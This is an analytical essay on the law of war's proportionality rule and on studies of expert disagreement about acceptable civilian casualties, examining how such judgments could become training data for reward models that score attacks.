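# Expert disagreement and label noise in human judgments on proportionality and targeting

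## The proportionality rule and how expert judgments become training data

The proportionality rule belongs to international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military gain. Commanders apply the rule every day, but no formula exists for it that a developer could program into a machine meant to make the same judgment or help with it. One alternative is to show commanders, legal advisers and operators a set of cases, record what they would accept, and train a model to reproduce the pattern.

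Experts who read the same case often disagree. Some of this disagreement is label noise, meaning variation that the experts themselves would not stand by, such as slips, misreadings and answers that change on repetition. Some is stable and remains when each expert judges the same case again with the same information. Removing the noise improves the data, but removing the stable disagreement discards a finding about the experts and may leave the impression of a single tradeoff between civilian harm and military advantage that none of them holds. Telling the two apart requires knowing what an expert can be wrong about, which depends first on the law.

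### Three judgments in one sentence

Article 51(5)(b) of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I, sets out the proportionality rule. It prohibits attacks that may be expected to kill or injure civilians, damage civilian objects, or both, to an extent "which would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that fails this test, and requires an attack already under way to stop if the excess becomes apparent.

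Anyone who applies the proportionality rule makes three judgments. The first is how much incidental harm to expect, meaning civilian death, injury or damage that the attacker does not aim to cause. The second is how much military advantage to expect. The third is whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records a 2016 meeting in Quebec, where the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Université Laval brought together about twenty military, academic and government experts. The experts described a process with two phases, in which the commander assigns a value to the expected harm and to the expected advantage, then compares the two.

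Estimating incidental harm is mostly a factual matter. Technologically advanced armed forces estimate it with a procedure called collateral damage estimation, which considers the munition, the location, the time of day, and whether the area is built up or crowded. Over many attacks, an analyst can compare these estimates with the harm that occurred. But deciding which harms count also requires legal judgment. The Quebec experts generally held that every civilian life has equal weight in law, but several added that commanders in practice apply a stricter standard when they expect to harm children. They disagreed on whether damage to property could ever outweigh a single life.

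Assessing military advantage involves both predicting an attack's effects and judging their value. According to Gisel, one expert said that the advantage of killing the leader of an armed group depends on how the death would affect future enemy operations: whether it would disorganize them, whether the attacker could exploit that, and how easily the group could replace the leader. These are predictions. The value of the disruption is a separate judgment that varies with the conflict, because gaining ground may matter more than killing fighters in some wars and less in others.

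Whether the harm is excessive is a value judgment. A body count can show that an estimate of eight deaths was wrong, but no later event could show that eight deaths were too many for a store of rockets. No treaty sets an exchange rate between lives and military advantage. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal attributed the difficulty to a comparison "between unlike quantities and values". Military manuals help little, since their examples are mostly obvious. Bombing a camp where refugees knit socks for soldiers is clearly excessive, and an air strike on an ammunition dump with a farmer ploughing the next field is clearly not. There is little case law on the hard cases between these.

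Some armed forces do use numbers. Standing orders in recent operations have set a figure for expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs approval from higher up. Gisel reports that this figure has fallen from double digits to single digits and sometimes to zero. It determines who decides, not whether the attack is lawful, so it does not supply the missing exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage. Other forces use a matrix that grades harm and advantage as low, medium or high, or in figures. High harm combined with low advantage is automatically treated as excessive, and some other combinations are referred up the chain of command. Many of the experts found such tools useful for supporting a commander's decision but not for replacing it. A model that scores attacks would be a finer-grained version of the matrix, and the same reservation applies to it.

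### The neighbouring rules

The proportionality rule applies only if the target is lawful. Under the principle of distinction, attackers may target combatants and military objectives, but never civilians as such. Article 52 of the Protocol defines an object as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage. If the target fails that test, the attack is unlawful however few civilians it would harm.

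Article 57 separately obliges planners to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize incidental harm. An attack can pass the proportionality test and still break this rule, for instance when a smaller bomb would have achieved the same result. According to the Quebec experts, American planners assess proportionality last, after taking precautions, while some European forces assess it early and then repeatedly. Some of the experts saw a risk that staff using the American sequence will treat an attack as proportionate merely because they have already done everything feasible to reduce the harm.

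States tied the two rules together when they negotiated the Protocol. Sari recounts in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025) that several delegations opposed any proportionality rule because they thought it would in essence permit attacks that kill civilians. Others found the draft too uncertain. A third group answered that a ban on all incidental harm would be unrealistic where soldiers and civilians are close together. The parties agreed to the rule after making it subject to the precautionary duties of Article 57.

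Lawyers still disagree about when the proportionality rule applies. The legal scholar Luigi Daniele has proposed that civilian harm is "incidental" only when it is the lesser effect of an attack. On that reading, an attack that would affect at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military objectives is indiscriminate, without any weighing of harm against military advantage. Sari rejects this as a radical re-reading that contradicts state practice. The disagreement can be hidden in collected judgments, because an expert who follows Daniele and an expert who weighs the case and finds the harm excessive will both write "unlawful". Only the second expert's answer contains information about the tradeoff between harm and advantage.

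### Who does what in a planned attack

In a planned attack, the commander decides. Analysts assess what the target is, what it does for the enemy, who lives nearby and what a given weapon would do to those people. The legal adviser, whose role is covered by Article 82 of the Protocol, gives an opinion on whether the attack would be lawful. Operators carry out the attack. The Quebec experts described a faster version of this arrangement in the tactical operations centre, which handles calls for fire support. The leader there usually decides based on advice from the artillery specialist, the legal adviser and whoever else is available.

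The rule still applies to the others under this division of labour. Every soldier acts for a party to the conflict, and several experts insisted that the rule applies to everyone who makes a decision, down to the person who pulls the trigger. A pilot who arrives and finds more civilians than the plan assumed must reassess, although pilots today may not see what they hit.

In the data, the same answer can mean different things depending on the expert's role. A commander who answers "acceptable" means he would order the attack. A legal adviser who gives the same answer may mean only that another officer could lawfully order it, even if she would not order it herself.

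### The reasonable commander

Courts usually judge a commander's decision by the test in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the case of the Bosnian Serb general who commanded the forces around Sarajevo. The trial chamber's test is whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the information the attacker had, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Courts applying it therefore cannot rely on hindsight, or excuse a commander who honestly saw no problem where any sensible officer would have seen one.

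The chamber wrote "person", while the phrase "reasonable military commander" comes from the committee's 2000 report on the NATO bombing. The committee accepted that assessments may differ with doctrine, combat experience and national military history, but expected many commanders to agree when the harm is clearly disproportionate. Together, the two sources give what lawyers now call the reasonable commander standard, which judges a decision by what a reasonably well-informed commander could have decided with the information available at the time.

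A standard of this form allows a range of decisions, so two commanders can reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the law. Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, observes that reasonable commanders often weigh the competing considerations differently even when the facts are relatively clear. At the Quebec meeting, one expert gave the example of an attack expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State group, along with two junior commanders and around fifteen civilians, and to damage a nearby school. The expert saw no straight answer. Another wondered whether the law was too imprecise, but most thought it could work while leaving practitioners a margin of appreciation, with a shared sense of where the outer limit lies.

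One expert at the meeting objected that the law necessarily aims at objective criteria and cannot prescribe a subjective evaluation. Some scholars cited by Gisel hold that the estimates of harm and advantage are subjective and that excessiveness is objective, which nearly reverses the division between fact and value drawn above. The wording in Galić is also a problem for the permissive reading. Taken literally, it could make an attack unlawful if one reasonable person could have expected excessive casualties, even if another would not have.

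Whether a dissenting answer in a dataset is an error depends on which of these readings is adopted. If each case has one correct verdict, the minority has made a mistake, and a majority vote is a crude way of correcting it. If the law leaves a margin, both answers are lawful within it, but a rater can still be wrong outside it. The second reading has more support among the people who apply the rule. However, nobody has defined the limits of the margin, so it is hard for whoever collects the data to separate lawful disagreement from error.

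The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes a disproportionate attack a war crime only when the harm is "clearly excessive". The Quebec experts agreed that the word "clearly" does not belong in the ordinary proportionality rule, but a legal adviser trained on criminal cases may still apply it and accept more deaths than a colleague who reads the same facts.

### One case on its way to a score

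Real proportionality decisions would be the natural training data. Gisel notes that technologically advanced forces usually document these decisions; some experts wanted states to publish the records after a war, while others feared that future enemies would exploit them. Anyone collecting training data without access to classified files has to write short cases (vignettes) and have people (raters) judge them.

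In an invented vignette, an armed group keeps rockets in a workshop at the edge of a town and will move them tomorrow. A large bomb would destroy all the rockets and, analysts estimate, kill eight civilians in the adjoining houses. A smaller bomb would destroy half the rockets and kill two civilians. The commander can also decide not to strike.

Ten raters read the vignette. The collector can ask each rater for a label (whether the large bomb would cause excessive harm), a pairwise choice (which of two options is better), or a harm threshold (the largest number of expected civilian deaths the rater would accept in this attack). Suppose that six raters call the large bomb acceptable and four call it excessive. One of the four misread "eight" as "eighteen". Another assumed that the group could not fire the rockets soon, which the vignette does not specify. The other two understood the case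 exactly as the majority did but gave more weight to eight lives.

The next step, a clerical one, is to turn the ten answers into a training file. Often the file has one row per case and records only the majority answer. The workshop is then labeled "not excessive", and all four dissents are lost, including the misreading and the two considered objections. The law gives no particular warrant for deciding by majority. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol advises that the interests of civilians should prevail when there is reason to hesitate. That advice addresses a decision-maker in doubt rather than a divided panel, but if it applies to panels at all, it weighs against the majority's answer here.

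A more careful collector keeps all ten rows and drops only the column that identifies the rater. This preserves the six-to-four split but loses the link between each rater's judgments on different vignettes. Suppose a second vignette also divides the panel six to four. If the same four raters object both times, the panel may contain two camps, each with a consistent view. If a different four object, the split may instead come from carelessness or from a detail that people read differently. Without the column, nobody can tell these cases apart. The rater's identity has become hidden context, which means it affects the judgment but the model never receives it as input.

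The developer uses the file to fit a reward model, usually a neural network that reads the case and one option and returns a single number. Training adjusts the network until the options that raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The standard formula for relating pairwise choices to scores is called the Bradley–Terry model. When six raters prefer the large bomb to the small one and four prefer the reverse, no pair of scores can match all ten choices, so the fitted model scores the large bomb slightly higher. Ten raters who all found the two options nearly equal can also produce a narrow gap like this.

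The finished model then scores options in cases no rater has seen. Software can use the scores to rank courses of action for a commander, or a developer can use them as the training signal for a second system. Some option always ranks first, even when every option would be unlawful, because a pairwise choice records only which option is better, not whether either is permissible. In the workshop case, the large bomb ranks first, and the commander cannot tell from the list that four raters in ten judged it excessive, or that one of the four had misread a number.

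## What happened when officers and scholars were asked for a number

Researchers have asked real experts much the same question that the fictional raters faced in the workshop example. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) asked 289 scholars, 234 military officers and 960 lay people how many civilian deaths they would accept in an attack on a lawful target. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) had already described the experiment at greater length in Hebrew, in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, which includes the scenarios, the tables and replies from two legal scholars. They call the experiment the first empirical test of an assumption behind discussions of the proportionality rule, that parties who accept the rule are able to apply it.

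Excessiveness is a value judgment, so the researchers could not mark the answers right or wrong. Instead, they tested reliability by measuring agreement among raters, sensitivity (whether raters accept more deaths when the target is worth more) and robustness (whether irrelevant details leave the answers unchanged). They gave agreement the most weight but considered it necessary, not sufficient, since experts can agree on a mistake.

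### Two targets and a blank to fill in

The scholars came from 11 countries and had published on the ethics or law of war. Nearly half each named philosophy and law as a field, and about 70 percent considered themselves qualified to join an official inquiry. The officers belonged to the US and Israeli armed forces and had served for 17 years on average, and 62 percent had combat experience. The sample of lay people resembled the US population in most respects.

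Every participant read two scenarios set in the same war. Country B has invaded country A to annex part of its territory, and after two weeks both sides have lost many soldiers and civilians. In one scenario, A has disabled part of B's air defences and can strike the headquarters of B's general staff, which would have considerable strategic value because it would damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, A can strike a relatively small air base. B has two other bases but makes significant use of this one, and the attack would have tactical value because it would reduce air strikes in the area. Both targets are close to a densely populated area, and the chance to attack will probably be gone tomorrow. In both scenarios, nobody can predict exactly how the attack would affect the outcome of the war or A's own losses.

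People often confuse the proportionality rule with the separate duty to choose the least harmful means. To keep the two apart, Statman and colleagues stipulated that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. The scenarios in their appendix are worded more loosely: the attacker cannot attack the target without possible harm to nearby civilians. A rater could still wonder whether a smaller bomb would gain the same advantage with less harm.

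The participants first said whether the target was a lawful one, leaving civilian harm aside. Well over 90 percent of the officers and about 90 percent of the scholars said yes for each target, but only 74 percent of the lay people did so for the headquarters and 70 percent for the air base. Those who said yes then chose one of four answers:

- the attack is permitted only if it endangers no civilian lives;
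- it is permitted at almost any cost in civilian lives;
- it is permitted only if it kills no more than a certain number of civilians, which the rater fills in;
- the rater cannot give a reasoned answer.

The number in the third answer is the rater's harm threshold.

The researchers also varied three details that should not affect the threshold. Some participants read about the headquarters first and others about the air base. Some read about a future attack and others about a past one. Broude and Levy (2019) point out in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that the law requires investigators to consider only the information available when the commander decided, so whether the attack had already happened should make no difference. Finally, some participants saw an estimate that the attack would kill about 30 civilians. This was an anchor, a figure that may pull a person's own estimate towards it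 even when it is irrelevant. These participants first said whether the attack was permitted at that toll, then gave their own limit.

The past-tense scenarios always stated that 30 civilians had died, so there were three versions (future without a number, future with 30, past with 30) in two orders, which matches the six groups that Statman and colleagues describe. No participant judged a past attack without seeing a number, so a simple comparison of past with future would mix the effect of tense with the effect of the anchor.

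### How far apart the answers were

Scholars and officers mostly named a maximum number of deaths, rather than answering that no deaths or almost any number would be acceptable. Lay people divided about evenly among the three answers. Statman and colleagues conclude that both expert groups understand the rule in the abstract, since it permits some harm, but not unlimited harm, when a lawful target has real value.

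The experts disagreed on where the limit lies. The table gives the harm thresholds that Statman and colleagues collected. Its last column divides their 75th percentile by their 25th.

| Group and target | Numerical answers | Median | 25th to 75th percentile | Mean | 75th ÷ 25th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars, headquarters | 66 | 125 | 50 to 500 | 2,027 | 10 |
| Officers, headquarters | 99 | 50 | 30 to 200 | 11,448 | 6.7 |
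| Lay people, headquarters | 196 | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 53,393 | 10 |
| Scholars, air base | 69 | 50 | 15 to 100 | 527 | 6.7 |
| Officers, air base | 99 | 50 | 20 to 100 | 30,888 | 5 |
| Lay people, air base | 160 | 40 | 12 to 100 | 90,259 | 8.3 |

A quarter of the scholars who gave a number for the headquarters would accept no more than 50 deaths, and another quarter would accept 500 or more. The means are far above the medians because a few people gave very large numbers. A single answer of one million would add about 10,100 to the mean of 99 answers, so one officer could account for most of the officers' mean for the headquarters. Among officers and lay people, the means also rank the targets in the wrong order. A developer who averaged the officers' raw thresholds would train a model to treat a small air base as justifying nearly three times as many deaths as the enemy's general staff.

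Statman and colleagues measured agreement without the extreme answers by dividing the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) by the median. They proposed 1 as a practical limit, so that the middle half of the answers would span no more than the median. American scholars, non-American scholars, American officers and Israeli officers all exceeded the limit for both targets. The non-American scholars came closest to it, with 1.15 for the headquarters, and the American officers were furthest from it, with 5.43 for the same target.

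The limit of 1 does not come from the law. If the reasonable commander standard allows officers to differ lawfully within a margin, then they can give different numbers and all be applying the rule correctly, but nobody has said how far apart those numbers can be. Still, 50 and 500 seem too far apart to fall within a narrow margin around a shared limit.

The figures also describe a minority of participants. Only 66 of the 289 scholars and 99 of the 234 officers gave a usable number for the headquarters. The others rejected the target, chose an extreme answer, said they could not answer or did not supply a number, and Statman and colleagues do not fully report how many did each. A scholar who declines because they think no defensible number exists has taken a position on the rule, but a dataset that records only thresholds omits it.

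### Why large numbers spread out

Statman and colleagues attribute part of the spread to the Weber–Fechner law, which holds that people become less sensitive to a given difference as the quantities grow. Most people notice the difference between 5 and 10 deaths more readily than between 505 and 510. Raters who think in large numbers therefore choose among figures that feel similar to them but are far apart.

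A simple model of the threshold leads to the same pattern. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, describes the missing quantity as a coefficient that multiplies the military value of an attack to give the permitted number of deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient," he adds. If T is a rater's threshold, V the value the rater sees in the target and c the rater's coefficient, then

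T = c × V, and therefore log T = log c + log V.

Suppose one rater's coefficient is ten times another's. They might answer 2 and 20 deaths for a minor target, a difference of 18, and 50 and 500 for an important one, a difference of 450. Their disagreement about the tradeoff is the same in both cases, and so is the distance between their answers on the logarithmic scale, which measures ratios rather than differences.

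How much respondents seem to agree depends on whether the spread of their answers is measured in deaths or as a ratio. The scholars' interquartile range shrinks about fivefold, from 450 deaths for the headquarters to 85 for the air base, but the ratio of their upper quartile to their lower quartile only falls from 10 to 6.7. For the headquarters, lay people agree no more than the experts in relative terms. Their ratio is 10, the same as the scholars' and larger than the officers', even though their interquartile range of 90 deaths is the smallest of the three groups.

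Taking logarithms also reduces the effect of extreme answers, but does not eliminate it. If five officers answer 10, 30, 50, 200 and 1,000,000, their mean is about 200,000. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 313, and the median is 50. The answers "no deaths" and "almost any number" have no usable logarithm. Anyone collecting these answers has to store them as separate categories, because replacing them with numbers such as 0.1 or ten million would make the average depend on an arbitrary choice.

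The logarithmic scale describes how people's answers vary, not how much lives are worth. The step from 10 deaths to 20 equals the step from 100 to 200 on that scale, but the experts at the Quebec meeting generally held that every civilian life has equal weight in law. A developer can reasonably fit thresholds on a logarithmic scale, but would need a separate justification for a model that treats the hundredth death as less serious than the tenth.

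### Americans and everyone else

Statman and colleagues looked for subgroups that might explain the spread. Philosophers, lawyers and political scientists did not differ substantially, and neither did officers with and without combat experience. Nationality made a large difference among both scholars and officers. For the headquarters, the interquartile range was 935 deaths among American scholars and 115 among the other scholars, and 950 among American officers and 83 among Israeli officers.

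The Americans also gave higher numbers, and Statman and colleagues connect the two findings with the Weber–Fechner law, under which the spread widens as the numbers rise. This cannot fully explain the difference, because if the spread grew in proportion to the numbers, dividing it by the median would produce similar ratios everywhere. Instead, the American officers' ratio for the headquarters is nearly five times that of the non-American scholars. The American officers seem both to accept more harm on average and to disagree more among themselves about the tradeoff.

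Pooling the officers' answers hides a difference between the two armies. The American officers' range of 950 and range-to-median ratio of 5.43 imply a median of about 175 deaths. The median for all officers was 50, and a pooled median always lies between the medians of its parts, so the Israeli median must have been 50 or lower. A model trained to reproduce 50 as "the officers' answer" would understate the typical American officer's answer by a factor of more than three. The pooled median also depends on how many officers from each army gave a number, so nationality matters when a collector chooses the experts.

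In their practical proposals, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman attribute the gap to the national or organizational culture of each army, since both sets of officers learn the same rule. The experiment does not test that explanation. Statman also told the Israel Democracy Institute that Israeli officers were far less tolerant of civilian casualties than "their international counterparts", though the only counterparts in the study were American.

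### Target value, order and the figure 30

The experts did better on sensitivity. For each rater, Statman and colleagues divided the threshold for the headquarters by the threshold for the air base. The average ratio was significantly above 1 for scholars and officers, but not for lay people. In the model above, the rater's coefficient cancels out of this ratio, so the ratio measures how much more valuable the rater finds the headquarters than the air base. Two officers can agree on this relative value and still differ tenfold on how many deaths either target justifies.

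However, an average of ratios exaggerates sensitivity. If one rater doubles the number for the headquarters and another halves it, their ratios of 2 and 0.5 average to 1.25, although the two changes cancel out. The officers' median was 50 for both targets, which is another reason for caution. Better evidence comes from a Cox regression, which medical researchers use to study survival times. Here the number of deaths replaces time, and a rater drops out at the number where they stop accepting more deaths. The method uses only the order of the answers, so the result is the same whether the largest is ten thousand or a million. A hazard ratio below 1 means that raters dropped out later and so accepted more deaths. For the headquarters compared with the air base, the hazard ratio was 0.47 among scholars and 0.65 among officers, both clearly significant. Among lay people it was 0.88, which was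 not significant.

As a group, the experts therefore judged that a more valuable target justifies more harm. A dataset that recorded only which of the two attacks could justify more deaths might show considerable agreement without showing the tenfold differences in how many deaths the experts considered justified.

Statman and colleagues used the same regression to test robustness and concluded that irrelevant details influenced scholars and lay people but not officers. The evidence for this contrast is weak. Scholars who saw the figure 30 tended to give lower thresholds (a ratio of 1.61), as one would expect of people whose usual answers are above 30. They gave higher thresholds when the headquarters came first (0.62) and when the attack was in the past (0.57). Only the order effect was significant even at the lenient 10 percent level. The anchoring effect was not significant in any group.

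The officers' ratio for the anchor was 0.97, which is almost no effect, but its standard error implies a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.8, which includes the scholars' 1.61. Officers may be harder to anchor than scholars, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the same effect in them, so a collector should not treat the result as proof that officers are immune. Nationality had a much larger effect than any of the irrelevant details. The ratio for American compared with Israeli officers was 0.24, meaning that at any number of deaths they still accepted, the Americans were about a quarter as likely as the Israelis to have reached their limit.

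### Agreement at the extremes

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman argue that experts still agree on extreme cases, so they do not infer from these results that experts know nothing about proportionality. In their view, nearly everyone would permit an attack when the expected harm is tiny compared with the military value, and forbid it when the harm is enormous by comparison. The examples in the military manuals come from these extremes. A Chatham House paper by Emanuela-Chiara Gillard, which Just Security quotes, repeats the example of a lone fuel tanker in the heart of a crowded city, where an attack would cause excessive harm.

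The experiment contained no such case, but it supports the claim indirectly, because a set of thresholds also predicts how raters would judge any particular number of deaths. Among the officers who gave a number for the headquarters, the 25th percentile was 30 civilian deaths and the 75th was 200. At least three quarters of them would therefore accept an attack expected to kill 10 civilians, and at least three quarters would reject one expected to kill 1,000. Between 30 and 200 deaths, at least a quarter would be on each side. If a collector asked these officers for a yes or no, the panel would look nearly unanimous at 10 deaths and divide about evenly at 50, even though their views would be the same in both cases.

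Even at the extremes, agreement depends on which raters are included. A rater who permits no civilian deaths disagrees with the majority about 10 deaths, and one who permits almost any number disagrees about 1,000. Such answers were uncommon among the experts, but the percentiles exclude them entirely. Statman and colleagues add that real dilemmas usually fall between the extremes, where the experts' answers vary widely.

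### What the scenarios left open

The scenarios were short, and their most important omission was the size of the military advantage. "Considerable strategic value" could mean that B's army stalls for a week or that a reserve command post takes over within an hour. Two officers who answer 30 and 200 may give lives and military advantage the same relative weight but assume the headquarters has a different military value. Mordechai Kremnitzer, one of the two legal scholars who replied to the study, lists such differing estimates among the causes of the disagreement. A commander planning the attack would have an intelligence assessment, and officers given the same assessment might agree more closely. The experiment therefore shows that experts give different numbers, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from how they weigh lives against military advantage.

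It is also unclear what "permitted" meant to the raters, because the question did not specify whether the attack had to be lawful or morally justified. Many of the scholars were philosophers, and the scenarios included the assumption that country A was morally justified in going to war. A lawyer should disregard that assumption, since the law of war binds both sides equally, whoever started the fighting, but a moral philosopher might think it decisive. Answers did not differ substantially between academic fields, which counts against a large effect of this kind, although 66 answers divided among several fields could easily be too few to detect a moderate one.

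The finer comparisons are weaker because they rest on few answers. For the headquarters, the scholars' answers average about 11 per group across the six groups, and the officers' about 16. If the 66 scholars who gave a number were split evenly between Americans and others, each quartile in the national comparison would depend on the eight or so lowest or highest answers. The regression table lists 82 scholars and 123 officers who gave at least one number, so only 53 scholars and 75 officers gave a number for both targets. The published figures also contain small inconsistencies. One table gives the number of officers as 243 instead of 234, and a chart gives their interquartile range for the headquarters as 183, although the percentiles imply 170. Neither changes the overall pattern, but the data are better evidence that Americans and Israelis differ than of exactly how much.

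The officers came from only two armies, both with decades of recent fighting, so the results are weak evidence about officers elsewhere. Each person also judged each scenario only once, so nobody can tell how much of the spread is label noise and how much is stable disagreement.

### Cohen's reply

Amichai Cohen, the other legal scholar who replied, accepts that experts do not agree on a number but disputes what follows from that. He says the study assumes that the proportionality rule exists to set a maximum number of civilian casualties. He describes another view, that the drafters deliberately left "excessive" vague and that the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care. He thinks this view, which lawyers seldom state outright, reflects how international law works in practice. According to Cohen, in the few cases where international criminal courts convicted someone of breaching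 the rule, the attackers had failed to take all precautions, and no court has ever convicted anyone for excessive civilian harm alone.

Cohen's duty of care requires a commander to gather the information about nearby civilians that a reasonable commander would, and to plan the attack to reduce harm to them as far as possible. The force must warn civilians unless a warning would undermine the operation. As far as time allows, the person who knows most about the likely effects should make the decision. After any attack that harms civilians, the force must independently establish whether it met these duties. An auditor can check each duty without first deciding how many civilian deaths would be proportionate to destroying a headquarters.

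The experiment cannot refute this account, because its designers stipulated that no less harmful means existed, which removed the element Cohen considers most important. Raters therefore had to judge proportionality separately from precautions. The stipulation may have been especially unnatural for these officers, because both the United States and Israel treat the duty to take precautions as part of the proportionality analysis, according to another article on Just Security.

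But Cohen's account does not answer the question the raters faced. Careful planning might reduce the expected deaths from 400 to 150, and the commander would still have to decide whether 150 is too many. Additional Protocol I makes the duty of precaution and the ban on excessive harm separate requirements, and the ban would add little if taking precautions were enough to satisfy it. Some of the Quebec experts worried that precautions would be treated as enough. Cohen gives good reasons to collect expert judgments on whether a commander took enough care, and those judgments may well be more consistent, but they would not give a developer the tradeoff between harm and advantage.

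### What to do in cases of doubt

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman end the Hebrew report by recommending that the rule stay, because experts can identify clearly excessive attacks and the drafters may have had only such attacks in mind. They would also require officers to consider civilian harm in less clear cases, even though the resulting judgment will not be reliable. Soldiers under threat tend to become more permissive about force, and the obligation to consider enemy civilians helps correct for that.

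The obvious policy for doubtful cases is to refrain from attacking and accept the risk of too much restraint. The paper sees a moral drawback in this too, since an army that holds back may leave its own civilians exposed or let an aggressor succeed. As a compromise, it suggests that states might refrain in cases of doubt when the conflict does not threaten their existence, and follow their best judgment when it does. Clearly excessive attacks would remain forbidden in both situations. In the wide range of less clear cases, commanders could decide either way, and nobody could conclusively defend or condemn the decision. Courts would then rarely have grounds to convict a soldier of breaching the rule, which the paper suggests is already the practice.

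One weakness of the compromise is that governments decide for themselves whether a war threatens their existence, and they have every reason to say that it does. The Protocol makes no exception for such wars. A policy of restraint in doubtful cases also requires knowing which cases are doubtful, and a dataset that keeps only the median of 50 doesn't show this. Anyone collecting data to support the policy has to record the spread of answers too.

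The authors rely instead on the duty to use the least harmful means, which they expect to give civilians considerable protection even where the proportionality rule gives no clear answer. Their view here is close to Cohen's. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether experts apply that duty reliably, and propose using the same methods to find out.

De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan later went further, arguing in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) that the wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. They suggest approaching the rule through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who acts rather than from rules or totals of harm and benefit. One might then ask whether a commander estimated the harm honestly and was truly reluctant to cause it, instead of whether 50 deaths were too many. This approach suits training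 officers better than training a model. Two conscientious commanders can still answer 30 and 200, and a developer who wanted to use only answers from commanders of good character would need a way to identify them without relying on their numbers.

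## Choosing which experts to ask

In 2000, a committee reported to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give military advantage and civilian harm the same relative values. It listed four questions that remain open even when everyone accepts the proportionality rule: how much weight to give each side of the comparison, what to count, over what time and area to measure it, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own forces to spare civilians. It added that the answers may depend on the background and values of the person deciding.

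The committee responded by deciding that the values of the "reasonable military commander" should count. Anyone who recruits a panel of raters makes a similar choice, accepting the committee's answer by recruiting only officers or rejecting it by recruiting human rights lawyers.

The legal standard doesn't settle who belongs on the panel, because the reasonable commander is a hypothetical person. Gisel records that one expert at the Quebec meeting wanted to drop "military commander" from the test, on the grounds that it came from criminal law. Several others wanted to keep it because they thought reasonableness should be judged from the position of someone with military training and experience. Under the first view, any well-informed, reasonable person could be a rater. The second requires raters to have military training but leaves open how many should be commanders, lawyers or pilots.

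### What each role knows

Commanders know the most about military advantage. They can judge whether their forces could exploit the loss of an enemy headquarters, and how soon the enemy would replace it. The Quebec experts thought that senior commanders also had more information, a larger staff, a broader view of the campaign, and enough distance from the battlefield to reduce stress. The experts also described a bias among people closer to the action, who may go ahead with a disproportionate attack because they have already put so much time and effort into tracking the target.

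Commanders are also responsible for their own troops, and protecting them can increase the danger to civilians. For part of the 1999 campaign, NATO aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet. The committee saw nothing inherently unlawful in flying out of reach of air defences, but acknowledged that crews at that height might not have been able to verify a target by eye. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, write that it is unclear how much risk commanders must accept for their forces. Two commanders who agree about the target and the civilians may therefore give different harm thresholds because they value their own soldiers' safety differently.

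Replacing officers with civilians from the same country would not remove this tilt. *Not Just a War Theory*, an article on American public opinion, finds that Americans are heavily biased towards protecting American soldiers. It also finds that most would risk some soldiers' lives to avert a larger number of foreign civilian deaths, and that they accept fewer civilian deaths when the target matters less.

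Legal advisers know which harms count and what the law requires before an attack. However, they usually rely on the commander and his staff for the value of the target, and these are often the people proposing the attack. If a commander and his own adviser both join a panel, their answers may look independent even though the adviser took the estimate of the military advantage from the commander.

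The adviser's position adds another pressure. Luban (2013), in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*, notes that military lawyers share their service's mission, although their job is often to restrain it. They may also worry that combat soldiers do not see them as real members of the unit, which tempts them to identify too closely with the commanders they advise. Luban cites interviews in which US military lawyers criticized a colleague who, out of loyalty to the command, had not reported war crimes by members of his unit. US military lawyers can take a dispute directly to more senior military lawyers. Luban thinks such arrangements help but do not remove the tension, though he also cites young Israeli military lawyers who stood up to commanders and stopped illegal operations.

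Operators may see things that nobody knew when the attack was planned. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft launched a laser-guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. The person controlling the weapon saw movement on the bridge too late to divert the bomb, and it hit a passenger train. The controller then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and the second bomb hit parts of it too. At least ten people died. That operator could tell a collector a great deal about what a crew can see and how late it can still stop an attack. But judging the bridge's value as a supply route to Serb forces in Kosovo takes knowledge of the wider campaign, which the view from the aircraft does not provide.

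Operators on the ground may see even less. The Quebec experts discussed a patrol ambushed in a city. In that situation, soldiers often cannot put their heads out of the vehicle without being shot, and any civilians nearby are hiding behind walls. The troops typically have neither the information nor the opportunity to weigh harm against advantage, although a soldier about to use a grenade launcher may still make a very quick calculation.

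There is little evidence on how operators differ from other raters. In the closest comparison, an experiment by Statman and colleagues, officers with and without combat experience gave similar answers. This doesn't show that pilots, infantry soldiers and staff officers would agree, since a pilot and an infantry officer can both have combat experience.

### Two communities of lawyers

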